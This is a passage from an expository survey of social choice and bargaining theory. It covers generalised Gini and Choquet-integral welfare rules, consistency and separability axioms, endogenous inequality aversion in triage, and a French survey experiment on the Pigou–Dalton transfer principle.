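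With three people there are two gaps between adjacent levels, and a common shift or change of unit leaves their ratio unchanged. These operations can turn (10, 4, 1) into (9, 3, 0) or (3, 1, 0), but not into (2, 1, 0). The weak axiom therefore allows a planner to judge (3, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0) by unrelated standards. The mean less half the standard deviation, for example, satisfies the weak axiom but violates rank-separability. Linear invariance excludes this rule because it also covers changes to one person's level while the others' stay fixed.

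### What a single choice costs

Most earlier work on bargaining dealt with rules that pick exactly one vector. Blackorby and colleagues found that only the egalitarian rule meets this requirement together with some of their axioms.

Ties prevent every generalised Gini rule except maximin from being both single-valued and continuous. Suppose a generalised Gini function gives some weight to people other than the worst off. Since weights never increase from the worst off to the best off, the second-lowest rank then has a positive weight. Fix everyone except two people at a high level of utility, and let those two trade utility at a rate equal to the ratio of the two lowest ranks' weights. Every utility vector from equality to the most unequal division then scores the same, so the rule selects many vectors, and breaking the tie would violate continuity. The argument also excludes the utilitarian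 sum, which is indifferent to every division of a fixed total.

Maximin can still have ties of another kind. If the first person can gain up to 6 and the second up to 3, independently of each other, then (3, 3) and (6, 3) have the same minimum. The egalitarian rule picks (3, 3), the largest equal gains, even though the first person could gain 3 more without reducing the second's gain.

Blackorby and colleagues conclude that the requirement of a single choice is "an assumption of substance" and not just a convenience. For a group that also accepts their invariance axioms, it settles the main ethical question, because a larger total can then never make up for a smaller gain to the worst off. A group that wants both a single choice and some trade-off between the total and the gain to the worst off can use the Nash rule on convex sets, but it has to give up linear invariance.

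### When some people leave

A choice rule is consistent if, when some members of a group leave with the utility they have received, it gives those who stay the same utility levels as before. The rule now chooses from the levels that the original feasible set allows for those who stay while the leavers keep theirs. A rule may fail this condition because a vector that suits three people may not suit the two who remain when one leaves.

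In the three-person tutoring example, where a unit takes 1, 2 and 5 hours for the first, second and third person, the Gini rule picks (4, 4, 0). If the third person leaves with nothing, the other two still have 12 hours. A unit for the second person takes twice as long as one for the first, which is below the two-person threshold of 3, so the rule picks (4, 4) again. If the first person leaves instead, taking 4 units, the other two have 8 hours left. A unit for the third person takes 2.5 times as long as one for the second, which is also below 3, so the rule gives them about 1.14 units each instead of 4 and 0.

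The difference comes from the weights. When the worst-off person leaves, the other two keep their ranks, and the ratio of the better-off person's weight to the worse-off person's stays at 1:3. When the best-off person leaves, the other two each move up a rank and that ratio changes from 3:5 to 1:3, which gives the worse-off of them a stronger claim than before.

Consistency is too strong for the Gini rule if it must hold no matter who leaves the group. If it must hold only when everyone who leaves is worse off than everyone who stays, the ratios between the weights of the upper ranks must be the same in every group, as they are with single-series weights. In *Consistency, replication invariance, and generalized gini bargaining solutions*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) characterise the single-series rules and some of their subclasses, using versions of consistency along with axioms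 for a fixed population.

The utilitarian rule is one of those subclasses. If a rule must be consistent both when the best off leave and when the worst off leave, the weights on any two neighbouring ranks must have the same ratio, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. If it must also be consistent when a middle person leaves, the weights on the first and third ranks must have this ratio too. Weights of 1, 2 and 4 fail because the ratio between those ranks is 4 instead of 2. Only equal weights, which give the utilitarian rule, meet all three requirements.

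Even the restricted version needs care when people have equal amounts. Suppose the group has 24 hours, and a unit takes 1 hour for the first person, 4 for the second and 3 for the third. The Gini rule picks (3, 3, 3). If the third person leaves with 3 units, which took 9 hours, the other two have 15 hours and the rule now picks (15, 0). Each unit the second person gives up provides 4 for the first, and with two people the worse off has only 3 times the weight of the better off. With the third person present, any loss to the second would have made that person the worst off of three, with a weight of 5 against the first person's 1.

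Consistency is attractive as a guarantee that an agreement will last when people collect their shares at different times, but it is less compelling as a principle of justice. A planner may reasonably want to know whether those who stay will end up worse off than someone who has already left with their share.

Adding replication invariance narrows the rules to the single-parameter Ginis. For two people, such a rule departs from equality when one person's gain is more than 2^δ − 1 times the other's loss. This threshold is 3 when δ is 2 and 7 when δ is 3.

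### Comparing one person's gain with another's

A threshold of 3 units for 1 is meaningful only if the two people's units are comparable. The Nash rule needs no such comparison because it gives the same division of hours in any units. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) defends this invariance on the ground that the choice of unit has no intrinsic meaning.

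The generalised Gini rules depend heavily on units. In the tutoring example with t = 2, the Gini rule picks (4, 4), which gives the first person 4 hours and the second 8. If the first person's unit is made half as large, the feasible set becomes u₁ + 4u₂ ≤ 24. A unit for the second person then takes 4 times as many hours as a unit for the first. This ratio is above the threshold, so the rule picks (24, 0) and gives the first person all 12 hours, although only the unit has changed.

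An arbitrator who cannot compare the two people's gains should therefore not use a generalised Gini rule. This conclusion does not follow if the gains can be compared. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* (Nakamura 2025) argues that when a welfare function is given from outside, the doubtful axiom in Nash's theorem is scale invariance, not independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nakamura replaces scale invariance with homogeneity, an axiom about common changes of scale, which the generalised Gini rules also satisfy.

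The Nash rule also has a drawback, because it ignores how the two people's units compare. If the second person needed 100 hours to gain one unit, the rule would still give each person 6 hours. The second person would gain 0.06 units, and the first would lose 6 units compared with having all the hours. We have good reason to call this wasteful if we know that the units are comparable, but otherwise we cannot tell whether it is.

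A generalised Gini rule compares people's gains over the disagreement point, which serves as each person's zero. The arbitrator therefore needs a common unit of utility but need not know whose life is going better overall.

Because the rule scores only people's gains from the agreement, it can fail to favour the worst off. It gives the largest weight to the person who gains least, who may be the richest person in the group. If a wealthy employer gains 2 units from a contract and a poor worker gains 5, the Gini rule treats the employer as the worse-off party and gives 1 more unit for the employer three times the weight of 1 more for the worker. Scoring people's overall levels of welfare instead would give priority to the worst-off person, as most egalitarians want. But it would require comparing levels as well as gains, and the rule might then pick an outcome that leaves the employer worse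 off than with no contract.

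## Choice rules that weight named people differently

Under a generalised Gini rule, a person's weight depends on how many people are better off, not on who they are. An arbitrator may have reasons to drop this anonymity. For example, one side of a negotiation may represent three people and the other only one person, or an earlier agreement may entitle somebody to more. Weights can then depend on names as well as ranks, and it is less obvious what inequality aversion means.

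### Weights for groups

A capacity v assigns every group of people a number from 0 to 1. The empty group gets 0, the whole population gets 1, and adding people to a group never lowers its number. The number for a pair need not equal the sum of the numbers for its two members.

To score a vector, rank the people and give each person a weight equal to the amount by which v rises when that person joins everyone ahead. The weighted sum of levels is the Choquet integral. If person 1 is ahead of person 2, who is ahead of person 3, it is

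W(u) = v({1})·u₁ + [v({1,2}) − v({1})]·u₂ + [1 − v({1,2})]·u₃

Suppose v is 0.2 for person 1 alone, 0.1 for person 2 or person 3 alone, 0.5 for {1,2}, 0.4 for {1,3} and 0.3 for {2,3}. In (10, 4, 1), the weights on persons 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the score is 3.7. In (1, 4, 10), the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is 2.5. Person 2 is in the middle both times, but has a weight of 0.3 when person 1 is best off and 0.2 when person 3 is.

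If v depends only on group size, the rule no longer depends on people's names. Setting v to 1/9 for every single person and 4/9 for every pair produces the Gini weights 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. Miranda, Grabisch and Gil (2007) recall in *Axiomatic structure of k-additive capacities* that a Choquet integral is a rank-weighted sum exactly when its capacity depends only on group size.

Miranda and colleagues also show that anonymity is the only axiom that separates the two. They start with a complete, transitive and continuous ranking that satisfies comonotonic additivity, never ranks a vector lower when people gain, and is not indifferent between all vectors. Such a ranking comes from exactly one capacity. To prove this, they take only the vectors that rank people in one particular order, and copy the ranking of these vectors to all other orders, as if people were interchangeable. The copy satisfies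 Weymark's axioms, so it is a weighted sum, and its weights also represent the original ranking for that order. They then repeat this for every other order.

The resulting lists of weights for two orders must give the same value to any vector that fits both orders. For example, the vector (1, 1, 0) fits both the order 1, 2, 3 and the order 2, 1, 3, so persons 1 and 2 must have the same combined weight, v({1,2}), in both. The last step uses Schmeidler's theorem, from *Integral representation without additivity* (1986), that a continuous function is a Choquet integral exactly when it is additive across comonotonic vectors.

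A planner who drops anonymity has many more judgements to make. Rank weights for ten people require 9 numbers, but a capacity requires 1,022, one for each group except the empty group and the whole. Miranda and colleagues study capacities that need fewer numbers because they allow interactions only within small groups. If only pairs interact, 54 numbers are enough for ten people.

### A rule that favours one of two people

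Let v be 0.4 for person 1, 0.2 for person 2 and 1 for both together. The score is

- 0.4·u₁ + 0.6·u₂ when person 1 is ahead
- 0.8·u₁ + 0.2·u₂ when person 2 is ahead

The person who is worse off gets the larger weight, but person 1 gets more weight than person 2 would in the same position. In the tutoring example, where u₁ + 2u₂ ≤ 12, the vector (4, 4) scores 4 and (12, 0) scores 4.8, so this rule picks (12, 0), while the Gini rule picks (4, 4).

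Person 1 gets everything if each unit taken from person 2 gives person 1 more than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 units. Person 2 gets everything only if each unit taken from person 1 gives person 2 more than 0.8/0.2 = 4 units. The Gini rule has a threshold of 3 in both directions.

| Hours per unit for persons 1 and 2 | Rule with v = 0.4 and 0.2 | Gini rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (12, 0) | (4, 4) |
| 2 and 1 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
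| 3.5 and 1 | (2.67, 2.67) | (0, 12) |
| 5 and 1 | (0, 12) | (0, 12) |

With fixed weights, giving person 1 more weight cannot be distinguished from correcting person 1's unit of utility. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 rank vectors exactly as equal weights do once person 1's utilities are doubled. Timonin (2016), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, points out that this ambiguity disappears when the people interact enough in the capacity. Here the indifference curves have a kink where u₁ = u₂, and doubling person 1's utilities would move the kink off the diagonal. The kink therefore shows the levels at which the planner considers the two people equally well off, and the weights on either side show who counts for more.

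### The smallest of several weighted sums

A capacity is supermodular if each person adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. A person's weight is what they add to the group of people ahead of them, so under a supermodular capacity it never falls when more people get ahead. In the two-person example, person 1's weight is 0.4 when ahead and 0.8 when behind, and person 2's is 0.2 when ahead and 0.6 when behind.

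With a supermodular capacity, the Choquet integral is the smallest of a set of weighted sums, one for each order in which people could join the group. To see why, take an order in which person j joins just before person i, although i is better off. Let A be the group that has already joined. If i and j switch places in the order, i's weight falls by

v(A∪{i,j}) − v(A∪{j}) − v(A∪{i}) + v(A)

and j's weight rises by the same amount. Supermodularity makes this amount zero or positive, and i has the higher level, so the switch cannot raise the sum. Repeated switches lead to the order from best off to worst off, which gives the Choquet integral. If the capacity depends only on group size, the sums are those from reordering one list of weights, as for the generalised Gini functions.

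These sums are the extremes of a larger set called the core, which contains every list of weights that adds up to 1 and gives each group at least its capacity. In the two-person example, person 1's weight in the core can be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. The smallest sum gives person 1 a weight of 0.4 when person 1 is ahead and 0.8 when person 1 is behind.

Economists came to capacities mainly through choice under uncertainty, where possible states of the world take the place of people. Barnett and Ding (2024), in *Expected Utility Maximization Under Weakened Assumptions Consistent with Behavioral Economics*, illustrate this with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices,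 because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. A capacity can fit them by giving red 1/3, black and yellow 1/6 each, "red or yellow" 1/2 and "black or yellow" 2/3. The bets on red, black, "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" are then worth about $33, $17, $67 and $50. This capacity is supermodular, and it gives "black or yellow" twice the combined weight of black and yellow.

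### Restricted invariance

In 2000, Ok and Zhou characterised all the choice rules that maximise a Choquet integral, which they describe as a welfare function that is linear on every set of vectors with the same rank order. Their restricted invariance axiom corresponds to Blackorby and colleagues' linear invariance.

By the theorem, if such an axiom also covered gains that change who is ahead, it would allow only sums with a fixed weight for each person.

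Linear invariance has the same limit, and deriving comonotonic additivity from it does not use anonymity. A planner who accepts linear invariance for the generalised Gini rules therefore has no similar reason to reject the Choquet rules. The two classes differ in whether names may matter, not in which gains may affect a choice.

### Several weighted sums at once

The inequality-averse multi-utilitarian rules that Hinojosa and colleagues characterised in 2008 include both the generalised Gini rules and the inequality-averse Choquet rules. The characterisation uses an invariance axiom weaker than both linear invariance and restricted invariance. Taken literally, the name describes a planner who calculates several weighted sums of utilities and maximises the smallest. The account below is reconstructed from that reading.

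With two people, every minimum of weighted sums is a Choquet integral. Person 1's weight determines each sum, and the smallest sum always uses the lowest available weight when person 1 is ahead and the highest when person 1 is behind. With three or more people, as Timonin notes, every supermodular Choquet integral is a minimum of weighted sums, but some minima of weighted sums are not Choquet integrals.

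Suppose a planner uses the smaller of these two sums:

- A = 0.5·u₁ + 0.25·u₂ + 0.25·u₃
- B = 0.2·u₁ + 0.4·u₂ + 0.4·u₃

A is smaller than B when person 1 has less than the average of the other two, and B is smaller when person 1 has more. Suppose the planner must choose between (3, 4, 0) and (2, 4, 1). In (3, 4, 0), person 1 has more than the others' average, so the score is B, which is 2.2. In (2, 4, 1), person 1 has less, so the score is A, which is 2.25. The planner therefore picks (2, 4, 1).

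Now suppose person 2 gains 4 more units under both options, which become (3, 8, 0) and (2, 8, 1). Person 1 is below the others' average in both, and the scores by A are 3.5 and 3.25, so the planner switches to the option that is better for person 1. Nobody has changed rank, so the switch violates linear invariance. The planner switches because person 1 has fallen far behind person 2 and now has a stronger claim. A Choquet integral cannot account for this, because its weights depend on the order of people and not on the distances between them.

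The planner keeps weak linear invariance, which covers only gains common to everybody. Together with some other conditions, this gives the whole class. A welfare function is concave if it scales with its argument and never ranks a mixture of two equally good vectors below them. A concave function is the smallest of its tangent planes, and scaling makes these planes pass through the origin, so each one is a weighted sum. The weights in each sum add up to 1 because of invariance to common gains, and none are negative because the function never falls when people gain.

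For three people, the mean minus half the standard deviation meets all these conditions, although it fails comonotonic additivity. It is therefore the smallest of infinitely many weighted sums.

### How the classes fit together

Each class in the table contains the one above it, and the last column gives the condition that it drops or weakens.

| Class | What the rule maximises | Condition given up |
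|---|---|---|
| Generalised Gini | The smallest sum over all reorderings of one list of weights | |
| Choquet, supermodular capacity | The smallest sum over the lists that one capacity generates | Anonymity |
| Inequality-averse multi-utilitarian | The smallest sum over any collection of lists | Invariance to one person's gains, which shrinks to invariance to common gains |
| Two-stage | The largest of several such smallest sums | The condition on mixtures |

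The first two steps are independent. The mean minus half the standard deviation belongs to the third class and treats everyone alike, so a planner who wants to abandon the generalised Ginis because of gaps between people doesn't have to give up anonymity.

The two-stage class comes from work on uncertainty by Chandrasekher and colleagues (2022), which Nakamura describes and adapts to bargaining. It contains every Choquet integral, whether or not the capacity is supermodular. For example, the median of three people is the largest of three minima, one for each pair. In (10, 4, 1) the pairs have minima of 4, 1 and 1, so the median is 4. Nakamura's own rules use weighted products instead of weighted sums. He interprets the two stages as an optimistic arbitrator who consults several inequality-averse experts and follows the most favourable one. Hinojosa and colleagues also extend their class to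 rules that favour inequality.

### Inequality aversion without anonymity

For generalised Gini functions, the condition on mixtures and the Pigou–Dalton principle are equivalent, since each holds exactly when the weights never decrease from the best off to the worst off. Without anonymity, the two conditions are no longer equivalent.

For Choquet integrals, the condition on mixtures is equivalent to a supermodular capacity. Barnett and Ding report the corresponding result for uncertainty, where the decision-maker's utility function must also be concave. The condition is weak because it compares each person's weight only with that same person's weight in other positions, requiring it to be at least as large when that person is behind as when ahead. For example, suppose a planner cares only about person 1, so that v = 1 for every group that contains person 1 and 0 for every other group. This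 planner meets the condition because person 1's weight never changes.

The Pigou–Dalton principle requires that, however people are ranked by utility, each person have at least as much weight as the next better-off person. For two people, this means v({1}) and v({2}) must each be at most 1/2, while supermodularity only requires that they add up to at most 1. The rule with v({1}) = 0.4 and v({2}) = 0.2 satisfies both conditions, and it picks (6, 6) when u₁ + u₂ ≤ 12. A rule with v({1}) = 0.7 and v({2}) = 0.2 is supermodular but violates Pigou–Dalton, and it picks (12, 0) from the same set.

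The transfer condition also keeps choices on the Lorenz–Pareto frontier, provided that all weights are positive, that weights strictly increase towards the worst off in every order, and that the feasible set is convex. Suppose y dominates x, and move a short way from x towards y. Nobody's rank changes, if one breaks any ties in x the way y does, so the score changes in proportion to

Σ wᵢyᵢ − Σ wᵢxᵢ

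where the wᵢ are the weights at x. Giving the same weights to people by their rank in y could only lower the first sum, and even that lower sum exceeds the second, because a generalised Gini function with these weights ranks y above x. The score therefore rises, and the rule does not pick x.

If the set of options has gaps, the short move may not be possible. When the only options are (6, 3) and (3, 6.5), the rule with 0.4 and 0.2 scores them at 4.2 and 3.7. It picks (6, 3), although (3, 6.5) has the same minimum and a larger total.

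The transfer condition is the more natural meaning of inequality aversion when each entry in the vector stands for one person, but it is the wrong test when entries stand for groups of different sizes. Suppose party 1 is three siblings who each gain u₁, and party 2 is one person who gains u₂. Giving the four people Gini weights of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, from best off to worst off, gives the siblings a combined weight of 9/16 when they are ahead and 15/16 when they are behind. This is a Choquet integral for the two parties, with v equal to the square of each party's share of the people, which is 9/16 for party 1 and 1/16 for party 2.

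The rule gives party 1 (the siblings) more weight than party 2 (the other person) even when party 1 is ahead, so it fails the transfer condition between parties. But lowering u₁ by 1 and raising u₂ by 1 takes 3 units in total from the siblings and gives the other person only 1, so this is not a Pigou–Dalton transfer between people. The capacity is still supermodular, and every person counts the same.

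## The case against rank weights, and how people judge transfers

Choice rules that give specific people different weights still let ranks matter. Other critics object to using ranks at all, because under rank weights the welfare of someone a decision does not affect can change which option is best.

### When a bystander changes the choice

A group can give two of its three members levels of 6 and 2, or of 4 and 3, while the third person's level is the same either way. Under the Gini weights of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, the better option still depends on the third person's level.

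| Third person's level | Score with (6, 2) | Score with (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12/9 | 13/9 |
| 10 | 38/9 | 37/9 |

Moving from (6, 2) to (4, 3) takes 2 units from one person and gives 1 to the other. If a third person has nothing, the first two are in the top two ranks, where the weights are in the ratio 1:3, so the gain outweighs the loss by 3 to 2. If the third person has 10, the first two are in the bottom two ranks, where the ratio is 3:5, so the loss outweighs the gain by 6 to 5. The rule prefers (4, 3) when the third person has less than 5.5 and (6, 2) when the third person has more.

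Critics think it is a mistake to let the third person's level settle a choice between the other two, since the third person has nothing at stake and might live in another country or have died long ago. They want the ranking to be separable, and usually favour adding up a concave function of each person's utility, so that the third person adds the same amount to both totals. With square roots, (6, 2) beats (4, 3) by 3.86 to 3.73, and with the Kolm–Pollak function −e^(−u), (4, 3) beats (6, 2) by −0.07 to −0.14, whatever the third person has. Separability also lets a planner judge a local policy without data on everybody else, and Sakamoto notes that it makes calculation easy.

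Defenders reply that inequality is a relation between people, so a planner has to consider other people's levels. If the third person has 10, the person who would drop from 6 to 4 is already behind somebody, and has a stronger claim than when nobody is ahead. Gajdos makes the same point with an example of an unaffected person whose gain leaves everybody equal. He adds that indices based on weaker axioms can represent a wider range of views on redistribution.

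This reply gives a reason why the third person might matter, but not why only that person's rank should matter. The choice changes when the third person's level rises from 5.4 to 5.6, although this barely affects inequality, and then stays the same however far ahead the third person gets.

The disagreement is partly about why to favour the worse off. A separable sum suits someone who wants to help people because their lives are going badly, since the level of a third person who is not part of the transfer is then irrelevant. That level matters to someone who objects to people being worse off than others.

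### What remains without separability

Dropping separability allows many more welfare functions if the zero and unit of the common utility scale are arbitrary. *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being* (Sakamoto, 2020) gives an elementary proof that covers the cases with and without separability.

For two people at neighbouring ranks, there is a level that would be as good as their actual levels if both people had it. In a group of two, this is the worse-off person's level plus a fixed fraction α of the gap between them. Ebert's rank-separability lets a planner who is comparing two sorted distributions ignore only the ranks at which the distributions agree, and this extends the formula to neighbouring ranks in larger groups. The transfer principle keeps α at or below 1/2.

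With the Gini weights, α, the weight on the richer of the two people, is 1/4 when they hold the top two ranks and 3/8 when they hold the bottom two. If the third person has nothing, (6, 2) is as good as 3 each and (4, 3) is as good as 3.25 each. If the third person has 10, the values are 3.5 and 3.375, so the ranking reverses.

Now suppose the ranking is fully separable. Whether the third person is above, below or between the other two cannot matter, so α must be the same for every pair of ranks. Let r be the ratio of the lower rank's weight to the higher rank's, which is (1 − α)/α. Rank 3 then has r² times the weight of rank 1, but these ranks are also a pair, so the ratio must also be r. Choice rules that stay consistent whoever leaves the group must meet the same condition. If α is strictly between 0 and 1, only equal weights satisfy it, which gives the sum of utilities.

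α can also be 0, which always gives priority to the worse-off person and leads to leximin, or 1, which always gives priority to the better-off person and leads to the opposite rule, leximax. The transfer principle rules out leximax, leaving the choice between the sum and leximin that Deschamps and Gevers found in 1978.

The critics' concave functions are missing from this list because their rankings depend on where zero is set. The sum of square roots ranks (6, 2) above (4, 3), but if we move the zero up by 2, the vectors become (4, 0) and (2, 1), which score 2 and 2.41, so the ranking reverses. Anyone who favours such a function must therefore hold that some levels of well-being are good or bad in themselves, not only compared with other levels.

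If the ranking is only rank-separable, α can differ between pairs of neighbouring ranks. Multiplying successive ratios gives the weights. For the Gini function, the ratios are 3 and 5/3, so the weights are 1, 3 and 5. If α is zero for some pair, people on the lower side of that pair have absolute priority over those above, and the ranking is a generalised leximin, which compares groups of ranks in turn. Continuity rules out zeros, so only rank-weighted sums remain.

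Continuity itself asks little of an egalitarian. Sakamoto proves that, for four or more people, it conflicts with only one of the equity axioms he considers, which he calls extreme equity. Under this axiom, any change that narrows the gap between two people is a strict improvement, however much the richer person loses. To see the conflict, start with (10, 6, 4, 1):

1. Raise the second person from 6 to 7 and take a tiny amount from the first. This is an improvement however tiny the amount, so by continuity raising the second person alone cannot make things worse.
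2. Lower the second person from 6 to 5 and give a tiny amount to the third. By the same reasoning, lowering the second person alone cannot make things worse.
3. Moving the second person up or down between the neighbours therefore makes no difference, and the same holds for the third person.
4. So (10, 5.5, 4.5, 1) is exactly as good as (10, 6, 4, 1), although under extreme equity it must be better.

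Applying rank weights to a concave function of well-being, as Sakamoto also proposes, does not remove the separability objection. With the weights 1, 3 and 5 applied to square roots, (3.5, 3) ranks above (6, 2) when the third person has nothing, but below it when the third person has 10. The concave function does address a different complaint, that generalised Ginis treat rich and poor societies alike.

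### Should inequality aversion depend on welfare?

A generalised Gini function ranks distributions the same way if every level doubles or halves. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, argue that medical practice does not follow this pattern. Under normal conditions, hospitals often give priority to the sickest patients. In emergencies, they use "crisis standards of care", which direct scarce equipment to the patients most likely to survive. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, staff at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans first evacuated patients who could walk and left the critically ill until last. Echenique and colleagues conclude that people accept inequality when it is needed for survival but not in times of abundance, so aversion to inequality should rise with welfare.

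Switching between two rules according to the level of welfare can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a planner maximises the mean survival chance in a crisis, defined as welfare below 0.4, and the minimum chance otherwise. Two patients have survival chances of 0.5 and 0.1, and one ventilator would double the chance of whoever gets it. Giving it to the stronger patient results in (1, 0.1), and giving it to the weaker one results in (0.5, 0.2). If the planner assumes a crisis, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and welfare is the mean, 0.55, which is not a crisis. If the planner assumes normal times, the weaker patient gets it and welfare is the minimum, 0.2, which is a crisis.

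Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the level of welfare that sets the weights to equal the level that results from them. In their simplest case, welfare v is a mixture of the mean and the minimum, and v is also the share of the minimum in the mixture:

v = (1 − v) × mean + v × minimum

As v rises, the left side goes up and the right side cannot, so there is exactly one solution:

v = mean / (1 + mean − minimum)

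The formula suits levels between 0 and 1, such as survival chances. For (1, 0.1), the mean is 0.55 and the minimum is 0.1, so v = 0.55/1.45, or about 0.38. Putting this back into the mixture gives 0.62 × 0.55 + 0.38 × 0.1, which is also about 0.38. For (0.5, 0.2), v = 0.35/1.15, or about 0.30, which is lower, so the stronger patient gets the ventilator.

If the share of the minimum were fixed at ρ, the mixture would be a generalised Gini function in which everyone has weight (1 − ρ)/n and the worst-off person has an extra ρ. With three people and ρ = 1/2, the weights are 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6. The self-referential function therefore amounts to using a different generalised Gini function at each level of welfare.

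The effect appears when all levels change in proportion. The function scores (0.9, 0.3) at 0.46, so the planner prefers (0.5, 0.5). When both distributions are halved, (0.45, 0.15) scores 0.26, and the planner prefers it to (0.25, 0.25). Under any generalised Gini function, halving every level cannot reverse the preference.

The main axiom of Echenique and colleagues allows this kind of reversal. If an unequal vector is better than an equal one, it must remain better when both shrink in the same proportion, but not necessarily when both grow. They combine this axiom with monotonicity, continuity, a condition on mixtures, and the requirement that mixing a vector with an equally good equal vector leaves welfare unchanged. A ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if welfare is the smallest weighted sum over a set of lists of weights that never shrinks as welfare rises. The set may contain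 only equal weights at low welfare and every possible list at high welfare.

The medical evidence supports the axiom less than it seems to. Suppose there are ten patients and six ventilators, with the same survival chances as before. The planner can treat all the frail patients first or as many strong ones as possible.

| Frail patients | Score if the frail come first | Score if the strong come first |
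|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.474 | 0.458 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.412 | 0.430 |

The planner puts the frail first when there is one of them and last when there are three, but so does a planner with a fixed ρ of 0.4. Treating a frail patient instead of a strong one means 0.4 fewer expected lives saved. The minimum rises only if every frail patient gets a ventilator, so raising it means 0.4 fewer lives saved when there is one frail patient and 1.2 fewer when there are three. Triage rules can therefore change in a crisis even though the planner's aversion to inequality has not. Telling the two explanations apart requires a case in which the available outcomes shrink in proportion.

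Other emergencies suggest the opposite attitude. During the 1997 Asian financial crisis, for example, Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest students. Echenique and colleagues also give an income example. Two people with $50,000 each may seem better than one with $95,000 and one with $25,000, while $190,000 and $50,000 may seem better than $100,000 each. The second comparison doubles every income in the first, which doesn't change how a generalised Gini function ranks the options, so no such function can fit both judgements. Echenique and colleagues also characterise this attitude, using sets of weights that shrink as welfare rises.

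Either version requires absolute levels of welfare to be meaningful. Echenique and colleagues accept this and have in mind measures such as life-years and survival probabilities. A negotiator who can compare people's gains but has no natural unit for them cannot tell whether the group's welfare is high or low, and so has reason to keep the fixed weights.

### A French experiment on transfers

Weymark's axioms include the Pigou–Dalton principle, which most economists who measure inequality take for granted. Other people are less sure of it. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) illustrate a possible reason with incomes of 6, 5, 2 and 1. Moving 1 unit from the second person to the third narrows the gap between them, but it leaves the poorest person further behind the third and takes nothing from the richest. If inequality is a relation between people, as the defenders of rank weights say, these side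 effects might count against the transfer.

In January 2021, Aymeric and Magdalou asked 1,028 people about such transfers in a web experiment. Quotas for gender, age, employment and income made the sample representative of France, though people with little schooling were under-represented. Respondents imagined a society of five identical people and compared two lists of incomes with the same total, such as (18, 14, 10, 6, 2) and (17, 14, 10, 6, 3). They said which list was less unequal, or ticked "equivalent". Each answered 44 questions, and 40 of these involved moving 1 unit (€1,000) from a richer to a poorer person. The other four were tests with an obvious answer, because one list gave everybody 10. The results below cover only the 448 people who passed all four tests.

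| Who gives and who receives | Less unequal after the transfer | More unequal | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The richest to the poorest | 67% | 8% | 25% |
| Someone else to the poorest | 59% | 12% | 29% |
| The richest to someone else | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Between two of the middle three | 39% | 18% | 42% |

According to the summary of the 2024 paper, up to 60% of respondents reject standard transfers. This figure adds the 18% of answers in the last row that called the result more unequal to the 42% that called it equivalent. The summary of the journal version, *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (Aymeric and Magdalou, 2025), gives a figure of up to 50%.

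The number of people who reject the transfer principle depends on which version is used. Both groups reject the strict version, under which every transfer must reduce inequality. The weak version in Weymark's theorem allows a transfer to leave welfare unchanged, so only the 18% contradict it. Someone who uses maximin, for example, would call every transfer between the middle three equivalent. The instructions also told people to tick "equivalent" if they could not decide, so these answers mix indifference with indecision.

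The pattern in the table also fits Gini weights better than it may appear to. For five people, moving 1 unit down one rank raises the Gini score by 2/25, and moving it from the richest to the poorest raises it by 8/25. A respondent who holds Gini values but makes mistakes would probably make more of them when a transfer changes the score less, and the transfers in the last row cover only one or two ranks. Such mistakes cannot explain why people preferred transfers to the poorest over transfers from the richest, since both groups of questions cover one, two and three ranks equally often. A single-parameter Gini with δ above 2 can explain this preference, because it gives more weight to changes near the bottom.

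The answers are also not all noise, since they varied with respondents' politics. Among those who placed themselves on the far left, 65% accepted transfers to the poorest from someone other than the richest, compared with 56% on the far right. For transfers from the richest to someone other than the poorest, the figures were 48% on the far left and 55% on the far right.

Respondents also judged a verbal statement of the principle. Among those who found the wording clear, 57% agreed that a transfer from a richer to a poorer person always reduces inequality in society as a whole, and 35% disagreed.

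### Which function fits the answers

Aymeric and Magdalou then fitted two welfare functions to each of the 448 respondents, allowing for random errors. The first, the utilitarian model behind the Atkinson index, adds up a power of each income. The second, which they call the extended Gini, weights people by rank, and its one-parameter form is the single-parameter Gini. Each function has one main parameter. The rank-weighted function fitted better for about 70% of respondents and the utilitarian one for just under 20%, though these shares differed slightly between the two fitting algorithms.

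The median estimate of δ was 2.23 with one algorithm and 2.04 with the other, close to the Gini function's value of 2. Individual estimates varied widely, and with both algorithms a quarter of respondents had a δ below about 1.4 and a quarter had one above 5.

A more flexible method estimated the weight at each rank separately, without assuming a formula. Only 10% of respondents with one algorithm, and 36% with the other, had weights that never decrease from the best off to the worst off, as a generalised Gini function requires. About 76% met a looser condition, that the richest k people, for any k, have no more than their proportional share of the total weight. Weights must meet this condition to approve every transfer in which everyone richer than a giver gives as much as that giver, and everyone poorer than a receiver gains as much as that receiver. The median weights were again close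 to the Gini weights.

The better fit supports rank weights over one rival, but it doesn't support generalised Gini functions as a class, because most people's estimated weights were out of order. With only 40 answers per person, random errors could easily put a few weights in the wrong order, and the difference between 10% and 36% shows how fragile these estimates are. The median also doesn't describe any actual respondent, because the middle value at each rank can come from a different person. Every pair of lists had the same total, so the answers don't measure how much income people would give up for equality.

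### Earlier questionnaires

Amiel and Cowell (1992) began this line of research in *Measurement of Income Inequality* with a questionnaire for students. Not all of the students accepted the transfer principle, and not all accepted decomposability, a property related to separability that concerns inequality within subgroups. The finding about the transfer principle matters to both sides of the dispute over separability, since sums of concave functions and generalised Gini functions both satisfy that principle.

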